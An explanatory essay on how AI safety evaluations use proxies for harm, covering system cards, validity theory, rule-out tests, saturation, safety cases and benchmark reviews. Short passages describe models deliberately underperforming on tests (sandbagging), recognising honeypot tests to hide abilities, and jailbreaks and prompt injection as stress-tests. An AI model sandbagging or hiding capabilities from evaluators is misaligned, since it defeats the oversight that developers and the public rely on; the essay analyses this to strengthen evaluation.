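# Do AI safety test suites measure the causes of harm or easy proxies for it?

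## Test batteries, risk pathways and proxies

Before a company releases a new AI model, it usually runs many tests of how dangerous the model could be. Some are lists of questions about biology or computer security. Others are requests that the model ought to refuse, tasks to carry out with software tools, or invented situations in which it could deceive someone or break a rule. A *battery* is the set of tests that an evaluator runs together on an AI system to support a judgement about its risk. Governments and outside firms run batteries too, though much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. One review covers 210 safety benchmarks.

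The smallest unit of a battery is the *item*, which is one question, prompt, task or scenario together with the rule that scores it. The scoring rule matters as much as the wording. For example, the HELM Safety leaderboard includes HarmBench, a public collection of 400 prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour from a model. Two language models grade each answer on a five-point scale, and the leaderboard averages their grades. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed those grades and counted an answer as a pass only if both judges had given it full marks. A lower cut-off would have produced a higher pass rate from the same answers.

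Other tests score a model both on refusing dangerous requests and on answering harmless ones, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first and fail the second. The biosecurity group SecureBio uses one such test for biological requests. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the benign ones.

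### One battery and the decisions that rest on it

Developers publish their test results in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, describes a fairly typical current test battery. Anthropic tested the model's knowledge and skill in areas relevant to chemical and biological weapons, its ability to attack computer systems, and how much it could speed up AI research. It measured how often the model responded harmlessly to single requests and in longer conversations. It also tested the model as an agent, a program that acts through tools over many steps. These tests recorded whether the model refused malicious tasks and whether it was vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that the agent reads.

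Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the slightly older Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains the two thresholds by which the company sorts models for chemical and biological risk. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic regards as the limiting factor in developing new weapons. Based on the test results, Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 at CB-1 and below CB-2, partly because the model had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had already considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. It therefore released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1. Because of the cyber results, it also set a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

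Test results can also affect who gets access to a model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model in two configurations. Anyone may use Fable, which is more restricted, while Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to people and organisations it has vetted.

OpenAI's procedure has a similar shape. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one group of tests for "High" biological capability, another for "Critical", and a separate set of "additional informational assessments". Outside testers can change the product as well. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant of the model, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused one class of risky biological requests. SecureBio told OpenAI, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. (The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout.)

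Benchmark scores can also affect a developer's legal duties. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. The developer of a model in the higher class has many more obligations. Most risk management remains voluntary, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the International AI Safety Report, but a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of the practices into law. Bengio and colleagues also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. Those companies were relying on what we may call a rule-out test, in which a model's failure counts as evidence that it cannot cause a given harm.

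### Constructs and proxies

Few of these decisions concern the test items themselves. Most concern something more general that the answers are supposed to reveal. The attribute a test is meant to measure is its *construct*. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish constructs, such as mathematical reasoning, which nobody can observe directly, from criteria, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook, which people can observe. Suppose a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Concluding that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert requires far more evidence than concluding that it can also solve the textbook's algebra questions, even though the score is the same in both cases.

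*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the construct people say it measures. *Predictive validity* is the degree to which a score predicts a later outcome outside the test. A test can have either without the other. For example, a quiz might measure chemistry knowledge very well but predict no accidents or attacks, because a lack of that knowledge was not what held attackers back.

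A *proxy* is something that evaluators measure in place of the thing of interest because it is easier to observe. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of EUREKA-Bench, a test in which the model devises new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology. OpenAI is concerned about open-ended scientific creativity, which might open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to foresee. Such creativity is difficult to score, so OpenAI measures the methods' accuracy on held-out data, which is easy to score, and their novelty, which can at least be graded. It calls the combination "a useful proxy for this capability". Using a proxy is acceptable, since almost every measurement of a construct relies on one, but how the proxy connects to the thing it replaces is always an open question.

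The constructs in safety testing are mainly *capabilities*, meaning what a model can do, and *propensities*, meaning what it tends to do. The battery for Opus 5.5 tests both. Anthropic tested how well the model could plan and run a covert influence campaign in simulation, using a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training so that refusals would not hide the skill. It tested how the ordinary model responds to malicious requests by counting refusals, and Opus 5.5 refused at the lowest rate of the models compared. Confusing capability with propensity leads to errors. A model that refuses to write a computer virus may still be able to write one, and a jailbreak may be enough to reveal this. A model that agrees but produces broken code has the propensity without the capability.

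### A risk pathway, worked through

A *risk pathway* is the chain of events and conditions by which an AI system would contribute to a particular harm. Online fraud is a convenient example because it is familiar and outlining it helps nobody commit it. Bengio and colleagues list scams and fraud among the documented misuses of AI, but say that systematic data on how common and severe they are is limited. The probabilities in this example are therefore invented.

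Suppose a fraudster using a chatbot must complete four steps, each of which can succeed only if the earlier ones have.

| Step | Chance of success | Chance for the whole chain if this step alone became certain |
|---|---|---|
| Write the message | 0.9 | 0.010 |
| Win the victim's trust | 0.05 | 0.180 |
| Obtain payment | 0.4 | 0.0225 |
| Move the money | 0.5 | 0.018 |

The chance that an attempt succeeds is the product of the four:

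0.9 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.009

That is nine successes in a thousand attempts. If a better model writes flawlessly, the writing step rises from 0.9 to 1 and the product rises to 0.010, which gives the fraudster one more victim per thousand attempts. If a different model writes no better than the original but raises the trust step from 0.05 to 0.15 because it is good at winning confidence, the product becomes 0.027, three times what it was. A writing test would give this model the same score as the original because it doesn't measure the trust step.

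The reason is that low probabilities have more room to rise. Doubling any of the four probabilities would double the product, but a probability of 0.9 cannot double. Raising a step's probability from *p* can multiply the product by at most 1/*p*, which is about 1.1 for writing and 20 for trust. Someone choosing what to test would do well to look first for the steps with low probabilities.

Real pathways are more complicated than this. A fraudster might skip a step, in which case the chain has branches and a single product no longer describes it. A well-written message might also help to win trust, so some of the effect of good writing would appear in the second row of the table. And the product is the success rate per attempt, whereas the harm also depends on the number of attempts. If a chatbot let the fraudster send ten times as many messages at the same cost, the number of victims would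 rise tenfold while the product stayed at 0.009. For that route to harm, it would be useful to measure the time or money each message takes, which a test of writing quality does not record.

The example also depends on a comparison with what people can do without AI. Fraudsters wrote letters long before chatbots, so part of the 0.9 reflects what they could already do. An AI system's *uplift* is how much more people achieve at a task with the system than without it. A model can do a step very well and still provide very little uplift if people could already manage that step alone.

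### How an item can relate to a step

Once the pathway is laid out, we can ask what connects any test item to the harm. The four possible answers support quite different conclusions, and the trust step illustrates all of them.

An item may *reproduce* the step. An evaluator could recruit volunteers, have the model converse with them under a false identity, and count how many come to believe it. The result estimates the trust probability itself for those people under those conditions. A high figure is direct evidence that the model can carry out this step, and a low one is evidence that the step remains an obstacle to fraud. How well either result applies to real fraud depends on how closely the test resembles it. Volunteers have no savings at stake, and they may be more or less suspicious than usual. The figure also doesn't give the chance of a completed fraud, which still depends on the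 other three steps.

An item may instead test a *precondition* of the step. For example, winning a stranger's trust over several weeks may require keeping a story straight, so the evaluator checks whether the model contradicts itself in a long conversation. If trust does require consistency, and the model stays consistent with probability *q*, then its probability of winning trust is at most *q*. Failing this test is therefore much more informative than passing it. If *q* is 0.02, the whole chain's probability of success is at most 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.0036. If *q* is 0.98, the probability of winning trust could still be 0.05 or 0.5. Even failure is informative only if the precondition is real and the model has to meet it without help, since a fraudster who keeps notes could correct a forgetful chatbot.

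Refusal tests often belong here. A model can help only if it complies, so reliable refusal removes its contribution to the step, at least for requests in that form. The fraudster may still rephrase the request or use another model.

A test score can also be connected to harm through a *common cause*. Fraud doesn't involve sitting a multiple-choice exam in social psychology, and many persuasive people would fail one. But larger models with more training may do better both at the exam and at winning trust, because general ability improves both. A new model with a high score is then probably more persuasive too, provided its developers built it in much the same way as the models that showed this pattern. The pattern gives no reason to expect that changing one would change the other. Drilling a model on exam questions will raise its score but may not affect its persuasiveness, and removing its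 textbook knowledge will lower the score but perhaps make no difference to a fraudster using it.

Finally, an item may have *no link* to the step. For example, a fraudster doesn't need to know the legal definition of fraud, though a question about it is on topic and might look relevant to someone browsing the test. If answers to such questions don't vary with persuasiveness, even indirectly, the scores support conclusions only about legal knowledge.

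Each of these relations holds between an item and a particular step, so one item can relate differently to different steps. A writing task reproduces the writing step, and the skill it tests may be a precondition of trust or merely share a cause with it. Scores alone often can't settle which, because either relation can make the two sets of scores rise together across models. To tell a precondition from a common cause, someone has to change what the item tests and see whether the step changes, or show in some other way how the step depends on it. This problem is most obvious with what SecureBio calls static evaluations, which are question-and-answer tests of a model's knowledge. Answering an exam question is rarely itself a step towards harm, so an evaluator who relies on such a test needs an argument for one of the indirect links.

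### Two accounts of validity

Psychologists have argued for decades about what it means for a test to measure something, and AI researchers have borrowed from two of their positions.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the test's outcomes. A thermometer qualifies because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think* (McCullough, 2017) describes two ways a measuring device can fall short. We may be reasonably confident that the attribute exists without being sure that it causes changes in the reading, or we may not know whether the attribute exists, and if it doesn't, no device could measure it.

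Both doubts apply readily to AI. "Dangerousness" might be a loose name for a dozen unrelated behaviours. Stewart and colleagues argue that a tendency to refuse harmful requests is a better candidate for a real attribute, because an identifiable training process instils it, so it could exist and could affect the answers. Whether it does affect them on a given test still has to be investigated. Borsboom and colleagues recommend studying the processes through which the attribute affects the score. They thought researchers had spent too much effort on how the attribute correlates with other attributes.

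Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, argues that validity belongs to a proposed interpretation or use of test scores, not to the test itself. His method is to write out the reasoning behind that interpretation or use as an argument and check each inference. For the psychology exam, the argument would have roughly four steps: the marking was correct; the score would have been similar on other questions of the same sort; models that do well on such questions are also good at winning people's trust in the real world; and a model with this score should therefore have extra safeguards. Each step needs its own support, and more ambitious claims need more of it. The exam could adequately support the claim that a model knows some psychology but offer almost no support for the claim that it is safe to release.

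Kane's position is close to the mainstream. Salaudeen and colleagues note that the major professional bodies in educational and psychological testing endorse a similar view, and they cite Borsboom as the dissenter. The dispute is partly about what the word "validity" should apply to, but the two accounts can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same test. Suppose the scores on a writing test depend only on writing ability. Borsboom and colleagues would call it a valid measure of writing ability, however the results were used. Kane would ask what the scores were for, and if a company used them to conclude that its chatbot posed little risk of fraud, he would find that the argument fails at the trust step. Suppose instead that a mixed set of items forecasts fraud losses accurately, but nobody can say what attribute the total score reflects. Kane could accept the test for the limited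 purpose of forecasting, given enough evidence that the forecasts hold up. Borsboom would say it measures nothing until someone identifies the attribute and shows that it produces the scores.

Each side has a reasonable complaint. Causal claims about hidden attributes are hard to establish, and Kane has resisted making validation depend on them. But a forecast that nobody can explain may fail without warning when developers change how they train their models, which they do every few months. An auditor who takes both complaints seriously has to find out what in the model makes the score go up or down, and check every inference from that score to the decision it is meant to support.

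## Arguments from theory on when a proxy is enough

Many items in safety test suites look nothing like the harm they stand for, and people disagree about how much that matters. Some think a simple test is good enough as long as no dangerous model would fail it. Others want evaluators to derive each test from a causal account of the harm, or to check the scores against real outcomes before relying on them. The most sceptical view is that a score cannot support a claim of safety unless someone knows what in the model produced it.

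### Easy tests that a dangerous model would pass

The case for easy tests starts from the idea that a model must be able to do certain easy tasks before it can do hard ones. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan, who works at the AI testing organisation METR, says that developers implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to justify releasing their models. If a model did badly on a biology quiz, it could hardly help anyone build a biological weapon. This reasoning works even if the quiz doesn't resemble weapon-making, as long as the quiz is easy enough that any dangerous model would pass. Such a test is conservative, because most of its mistakes are harmless models that it flags as possibly dangerous. Evaluators then have to look at those models more closely, but the mistakes don't put anyone in danger.

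How far failing a test is evidence that a model is dangerous depends on how often dangerous and harmless models fail it. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the test is failed by 2% of the dangerous models and 60% of the harmless ones. Then 2 dangerous models and 540 harmless ones fail, so a model that fails has a 2 in 542 chance (about 0.4%) of being dangerous. The other 98 dangerous models pass, along with 360 harmless ones, so a model that passes has a 98 in 458 chance (about 21%) of being dangerous.

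Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(result | dangerous) / P(result | harmless)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. For a failure it is 0.02/0.60, or 1/30, so the odds of danger fall from 1:9 to 1:270. For a pass it is 0.98/0.40, or 2.45, so the odds rise only to about 1:3.7. The ratio doesn't depend on the evaluator's initial estimate. Someone who initially thought the model had a 50% chance of being dangerous would lower that to about 3% after a failure.

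Changing either failure rate can spoil the test. The table keeps the prior at 10%.

| Dangerous models that fail | Harmless models that fail | Chance of danger after a failure | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 0.4% | 21% |
| 30% | 60% | 5% | 16% |
| 2% | 1% | 18% | 10% |

The argument for cheap tests depends heavily on dangerous models failing them only 2% of the time, and in practice evaluators don't know that figure. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that there is no principled way to tell whether evaluators have seen a model's best performance. A failure therefore puts no upper limit on what the model can do, although a success proves that it can do at least that much. Their example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common type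 of software flaw. Another team gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. If weak testing made dangerous models fail 30% of the time, as in the second row of the table, a failure would leave a 5% chance of danger, more than ten times the chance when they fail 2% of the time.

Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for misuse. To rule it out, evaluators only need to get more out of the model than an attacker could, even if they don't find its true limit. They may have advantages over attackers, such as a version without safety training or permission to train the model further on the dangerous task. They would lose those advantages if someone stole or published the model's weights, the numbers that define it. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not governments, and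 that the evaluations of 2024 fell short of this standard. The exception doesn't cover a model that acts against its developers on its own, because such a model might use abilities that no evaluator had found.

### How many failures are enough

Running more trials makes an evaluator less likely to miss a dangerous capability by chance, but it doesn't make up for a poor test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat a claim that a model lacks a capability as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator chooses a success rate that would be unsafe, runs a number of independent trials, and works out whether the model succeeded too rarely for that rate to be plausible. Suppose the unsafe rate is 1% and the model fails 300 times in a row. If its true success rate were 1%, the probability of that happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the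 evaluator could reject the unsafe rate at the conventional 5% threshold. But 300 attempts with the same poor tools aren't independent in the relevant sense, because they all share one weakness.

A similar calculation applies when evaluators send a model many harmful requests and it gives no harmful answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a model that produces harm at some rate *p* with a model that produces it half as often. For a clean record on *n* prompts, the likelihood ratio is:

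[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a public benchmark, has 520 prompts. If *p* is 1 in 100, a clean record on it would reduce the chance that the model is the worse of the two from 10% to 0.8%. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the chance would fall only to 7.9%. For harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean record on 100,000 prompts wouldn't halve the odds. Kaur concludes that benchmarks can be quite good evidence about common harms, but that for very rare ones developers should look for another kind of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

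### When nearly every model passes

In the last row of the table, harmless models have improved at the test until only 1% fail. Now 891 harmless models pass along with the 98 dangerous ones, so the chance that a passing model is dangerous is 9.9%, almost what it was before the test. A failure would be mildly alarming, because dangerous models fail twice as often as harmless ones in this row, but only 11 models in 1,000 fail at all. This is called *saturation*, when nearly all current models score near the top, so the test no longer separates them.

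Tests can saturate quickly. LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, appeared in July 2024. By that September, according to Transformer, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. In the same article, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted that arguments from inability would fail within a year. He was partly right. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 at CB-1, so the company no longer argues from inability about known weapons, but it still does about novel ones (CB-2). MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, bases that remaining argument mainly on the model's poor strategic judgement and weak ideas in exercises that people ran by hand, rather than on tests that are easy to run.

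A saturated test can fail both to show that a risk is present and to rule it out. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets of the influence campaign were simulated. By the logic of the table, the pass did show little, but the test could no longer rule anything out either. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, has asked for benchmarks that can rule risks *in*, meaning that strong performance would be good evidence of danger. It notes that Cybench, a set of security exercises, measures a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability and doesn't directly test whether a model can discover the most valuable unknown flaws.

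Most of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6's autonomy had saturated, so the company argued mainly from a survey of 16 staff that the model couldn't automate AI research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises the survey. On the crucial question of whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, the lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Five people initially gave a different answer, and Anthropic followed up with them. METR judged the evidence inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own test results and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research.

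### Deriving the test from the harm

METR also objected that Anthropic had left a step in its argument implicit. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research and used the result as an early proxy for research in other dangerous fields. METR thinks the proxy is probably sound, but wants an explicit argument that AI research would become risky before the other fields do, ideally with evidence comparing them. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) had already argued more generally that developers should state and defend the assumptions their evaluations rest on. The need to defend these assumptions is the best reason to derive tests from a causal account of the harm, because without one it is very hard to say what a model's failure on a test rules out.

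Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show in *Safety case template for frontier AI* what a derivation could look like for cyberattacks, but don't claim that every test must follow their template. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. They use an *inability argument*, which is that the system is safe because it couldn't do the harmful thing even without safeguards.

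The argument starts from the claim that the cyber risk is acceptable, and the developer breaks this down into risk models. Each risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target, such as a person with no technical expertise who uses the AI system to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer begins with the attacks that demand the least skill, since a system that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. (The reasoning behind cheap tests reappears here, now applied to attacks instead of quizzes.)

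Next the developer chooses proxy tasks. For this risk model, Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the system has to find a string of characters hidden in a target computer. Scoring is easy because the system either finds the string or doesn't. The threshold is how well a cybersecurity apprentice, the next rank of attacker, would do on the same exercises. Evaluators then run the tests, and if the system scores below the threshold, the developer concludes that it can't raise the untrained attacker to the apprentice's level.

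| Link in the argument | What the developer has to show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| From acceptable risk to risk models | The list includes the easiest routes to serious harm | Governments may keep some attack methods secret, or AI may make possible an attack with no precedent |
| From risk model to proxy task | Failing the exercises really implies inability in the field, and the threshold matches what real attackers can do | A developer under commercial pressure may choose tasks that its system does badly, or skills may combine in ways that separate scores miss |
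| From proxy task to test result | The evaluators got as much out of the system as the attacker would | The evaluators may use weak prompts and tools, the attacker may have better training data, or the system may underperform on purpose |

Goemans and colleagues call these possible failures *defeaters* and write them into the argument beside the claims they threaten. Their template treats each claim as true or false, but they suggest that developers could attach probabilities instead. For example, a developer who was 90% confident in each of four independent claims could be only 66% confident that all four were true. The argument as a whole would then provide much less assurance than any one of its claims appeared to. The remaining 34% wouldn't be the chance of danger, because a model can be harmless even when the argument for its harmlessness is broken.

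One of the defeaters, deliberate underperformance or *sandbagging*, looks more serious now than it did in 2024. Goemans and colleagues described it then as hypothetical and thought models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Two years later, Kaur cites research in which language models could strategically underperform on tests, and says the problem is not hypothetical.

The main objection to deriving tests from a causal account of harm is that the account may be wrong, and the tests would then repeat its mistakes. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator thezvi objects that Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is based on a single bottleneck, rare expert talent, when weapon-makers face many barriers and a well-funded state might manage with second-tier virologists. If so, a model could fail every test of top-level expertise and still help a weapons programme overcome some other obstacle.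 A broad set of crude tests might detect that help. Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators are likely to overlook some threats, and Goemans and colleagues concede that nobody can be sure a list of risk models is complete.

### Checking the proxy against outcomes

Medicine has much more experience with proxies than AI does, and some of it is grim. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that a trial uses in place of a slower or rarer outcome, such as stroke. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989 that a surrogate is adequate if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Statisticians usually break this down into four conditions:

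- the treatment changes the surrogate;
- the treatment changes the outcome;
- the surrogate predicts the outcome;
- among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

If *Z* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *T* the true outcome, the last condition is P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*). It is the hardest to meet because the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome.

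The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose main results were published in 1991, is the standard warning against relying on a proxy. Heart attack survivors who had frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The trial took patients in whom the drugs had done this and randomly assigned them to continue with a drug or switch to a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs also affected the heart in ways that the count of irregular beats didn't capture.

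In AI testing, the "treatment" is whatever changed between one model and the next. Suppose a developer's new safety training halves the harmful answers on a refusal benchmark, but the same update makes the model more persuasive. A fraudster who can rephrase requests might then do better with the new model, even though the surrogate improved. The parallel also implies that checking a proxy once isn't enough, because Prentice's conditions concern a particular treatment. A surrogate that works for one drug may fail for another, and a benchmark that tracked harm across last year's models may stop doing so when developers change their training methods.

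Few people in AI hold the strict view that only validation against outcomes can justify trusting a score, but some come close. Kaur draws on surrogate-endpoint theory to argue that a proxy supports claims about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population of interest. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a milder standard, in which researchers would measure how similar tasks are and check that a proxy task predicts performance on others within a set range of similarity before extending its findings to less similar tasks. It suggests requiring an *R*² above 0.25 on new data, meaning that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in performance. This is a modest threshold, equivalent to a correlation of 0.5 in the simplest case, and the paper's safe tasks are still fairly different from an actual attack.

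For the worst harms, there are no outcomes to check a proxy against. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends proxies because having people attempt real attacks would be unethical and dangerous. For common harms such as fraud, developers can compare test results with what happens after release, but by then they have already decided to release the model. Salaudeen and colleagues also warn against discarding every score that isn't fully validated, since it may still support a narrower claim. A refusal benchmark that hasn't predicted any real harm can still show how a model answers the kind of request it tests.

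### What happens when developers train on the proxy

Even a proxy with a good record can stop working once people try to improve their scores on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, in a discussion of monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. This problem is now usually called *Goodhart's law*. Proxies that are correlated with the harm only because the two share a cause are especially vulnerable.

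The psychology exam and the skill of winning trust had such a link through general ability, which we can write as:

exam score = *G* + *D* + noise

skill at winning trust = *G* + noise

Here *G* is general ability and *D* is drilling, the extra marks a developer gains by training on similar questions. Suppose *G* has a variance of 1 across models and each noise term is independent, with a variance of 0.25. If nobody drills, the correlation between the exam and the skill of winning trust is 1/1.25, or 0.8. Now suppose developers drill by varying amounts unrelated to *G*, so that *D* has a variance of 4. The correlation falls to 1/√(5.25 × 1.25), or about 0.39, even though no model's skill has changed.

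Overstating a model's danger is a less serious error than overstating its safety. Training a model on a proxy test for a dangerous skill makes it look more dangerous than it is, which is wasteful but fairly harmless. Developers have more reason to train for tests on which a good score makes the model look safe. If they train on requests like those in a refusal test, the model may refuse those requests perfectly and still comply when someone words them differently.

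A proxy is more reliable when it measures something the harm requires. If a fraud requires a model that can keep its account consistent, then training that destroys this ability also blocks the fraud. But the training might only make the model contradict itself during tests, which would not block the fraud, so an evaluator would still have to find out which had happened.

Common causes can also prevent early warnings. Developers hope to see a simpler "precursor" ability before a dangerous one, so they have time to add safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart point out that if a third factor produces both abilities, both may first appear in the same model. Earlier models would then correctly test negative for the precursor, and developers would get no warning before the dangerous model appeared.

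### Whether anyone needs to know the mechanism

The most sceptical position is that we can't support a safety claim without knowing what happens inside the model, or at least having a justified theory of it. A model that had memorised the answers to a test and could do nothing else would score like a skilled model. One that recognised test questions and deliberately got them wrong would score like an incompetent model. Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference in either case.

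Barnett and Thiergart come close to this view for autonomous AI systems. They say that as long as evaluators only observe behaviour, more thorough testing can't establish that a capability is absent or that a system's aims are safe. For example, a "honeypot" test gives a model an apparent chance to do harm undetected. If the model does harm, something is wrong, but if it doesn't, it may have recognised the test. Further training can sometimes force a model to reveal an ability it is deliberately hiding, but this requires examples of the task done well, and nobody has examples of attacks that no human has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart still accept successes as proof of capability, and they think sufficiently good testing could in principle assess misuse.

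*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that people don't always need a single established explanation before they can justifiably act. The evidence required should depend on the claim, how severe a mistake would be, whether it could be reversed, and what the alternatives are. Medicine offers some support. Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. An untested explanation, meanwhile, may give people more confidence than it deserves. Doctors who suppressed irregular heartbeats had a plausible mechanism in mind, but acting on it killed people.

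But aspirin had a long record of use, and a trial that counted deaths exposed the heart drugs. An evaluator who wants to rule out a catastrophe that has never happened has neither, so the case for safety must rely much more on mechanism and on assumptions that others can inspect. It also matters whether a release can be reversed. A company that finds its hosted chatbot helping fraudsters can change the model or withdraw it. Goemans and colleagues note that nobody can effectively recall an open-source system, because people can copy and redistribute it. The same failed test might therefore justify releasing a model through a company's own servers but not publishing its weights.

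## Reviews of how test suites are chosen and what they cover

A test suite provides evidence only about the risks its designers chose to test. Several groups of researchers have tried to find out what designers tend to choose. Most collected published *benchmarks*, sets of items that people reuse to compare models, and counted how many had certain features.

### What 210 safety benchmarks have in common

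Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They searched the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, and a preprint library, for papers that mentioned a benchmark and a term such as "safety", "fairness", "privacy" or "adversarial". They coded the benchmarks in batches until they found no new patterns. This seemed to happen after 160, and they continued to 210 to make sure. Two researchers first practised on ten benchmarks and discussed their disagreements. The whole team then divided up the benchmarks, and a second person checked each person's work.

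| Feature | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of test data | 186 | 89% |
| Tests only known risks, defined in advance | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or wholly on a pass-or-fail rate | 166 | 79% |
| Uses isolated single exchanges with the model | 143 | 68% |
| Grounds its definitions or proxies in an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
| Names risks that it leaves out | 72 | 34% |
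| Distinguishes degrees of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Gives a principled reason for those degrees | 14 | 7% |

The sample isn't random, and its definition of safety is broad enough to include tests of social bias and privacy leaks alongside tests of whether a model helps people make weapons. The percentages therefore don't describe the tests a developer runs before releasing a model. Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative of trends, though the larger proportions would hold up even with a fair number of coding mistakes.

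The 81% figure comes from sorting benchmarks by whether people are aware of the risk being tested and whether they understand it. A further 33 benchmarks test for new forms of a familiar risk, for example by generating jailbreaks that nobody has tried. Five test for problems that other researchers have documented but safety testers have mostly ignored, such as models performing worse on data unlike their training data. Only two test for behaviour that nobody had anticipated. One of these, LLMArena, has several models interact and has revealed herding, in which models copy each other.

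Developers ought to test for known risks such as fraud, but it would be a mistake to treat good results on those risks as reassurance about everything else. About two-thirds of the benchmarks come with no warning about what they omit.

The reliance on single exchanges matters more to whether items track the causes of harm. A test with one message and one reply can't reproduce the weeks a fraudster may spend winning a victim's trust, though it might still test a precondition for the fraud. For other harms, a single exchange may be quite realistic because the attacker needs only one good answer.

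Pass-or-fail scoring does not show how bad the failures are. Yu and colleagues criticise HarmBench for reporting one attack success rate across very different kinds of harm. A model that reproduces copyrighted lyrics on ten prompts gets the same score as one that gives advice on chemical weapons on ten prompts. Yu and colleagues suggest grading severity and weighting failure rates by how often real users make each kind of request.

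The 38% figure is the closest the review comes to counting benchmarks that explain what causes harm, and it probably overstates their number. A benchmark can ground its definitions in an established framework by borrowing a list of forbidden topics from a regulation or a company's usage policy. Such a list identifies what the regulator or company wants to prevent, but it doesn't have to explain how a model's answer would cause it.

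### How designers define, sample and score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed language model benchmarks in general. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, to 2,189. Screening by a language model left 522, which 29 expert reviewers read, keeping 445. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks, or about 36, concerned alignment. The review is therefore more informative about tests of skills such as reasoning and coding, but designers of dangerous-capability tests face many of the same choices.

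About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the concept had many possible definitions or no clear one. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example. Two benchmarks that define harmlessness differently could give the same model different ratings, even if both were scored correctly.

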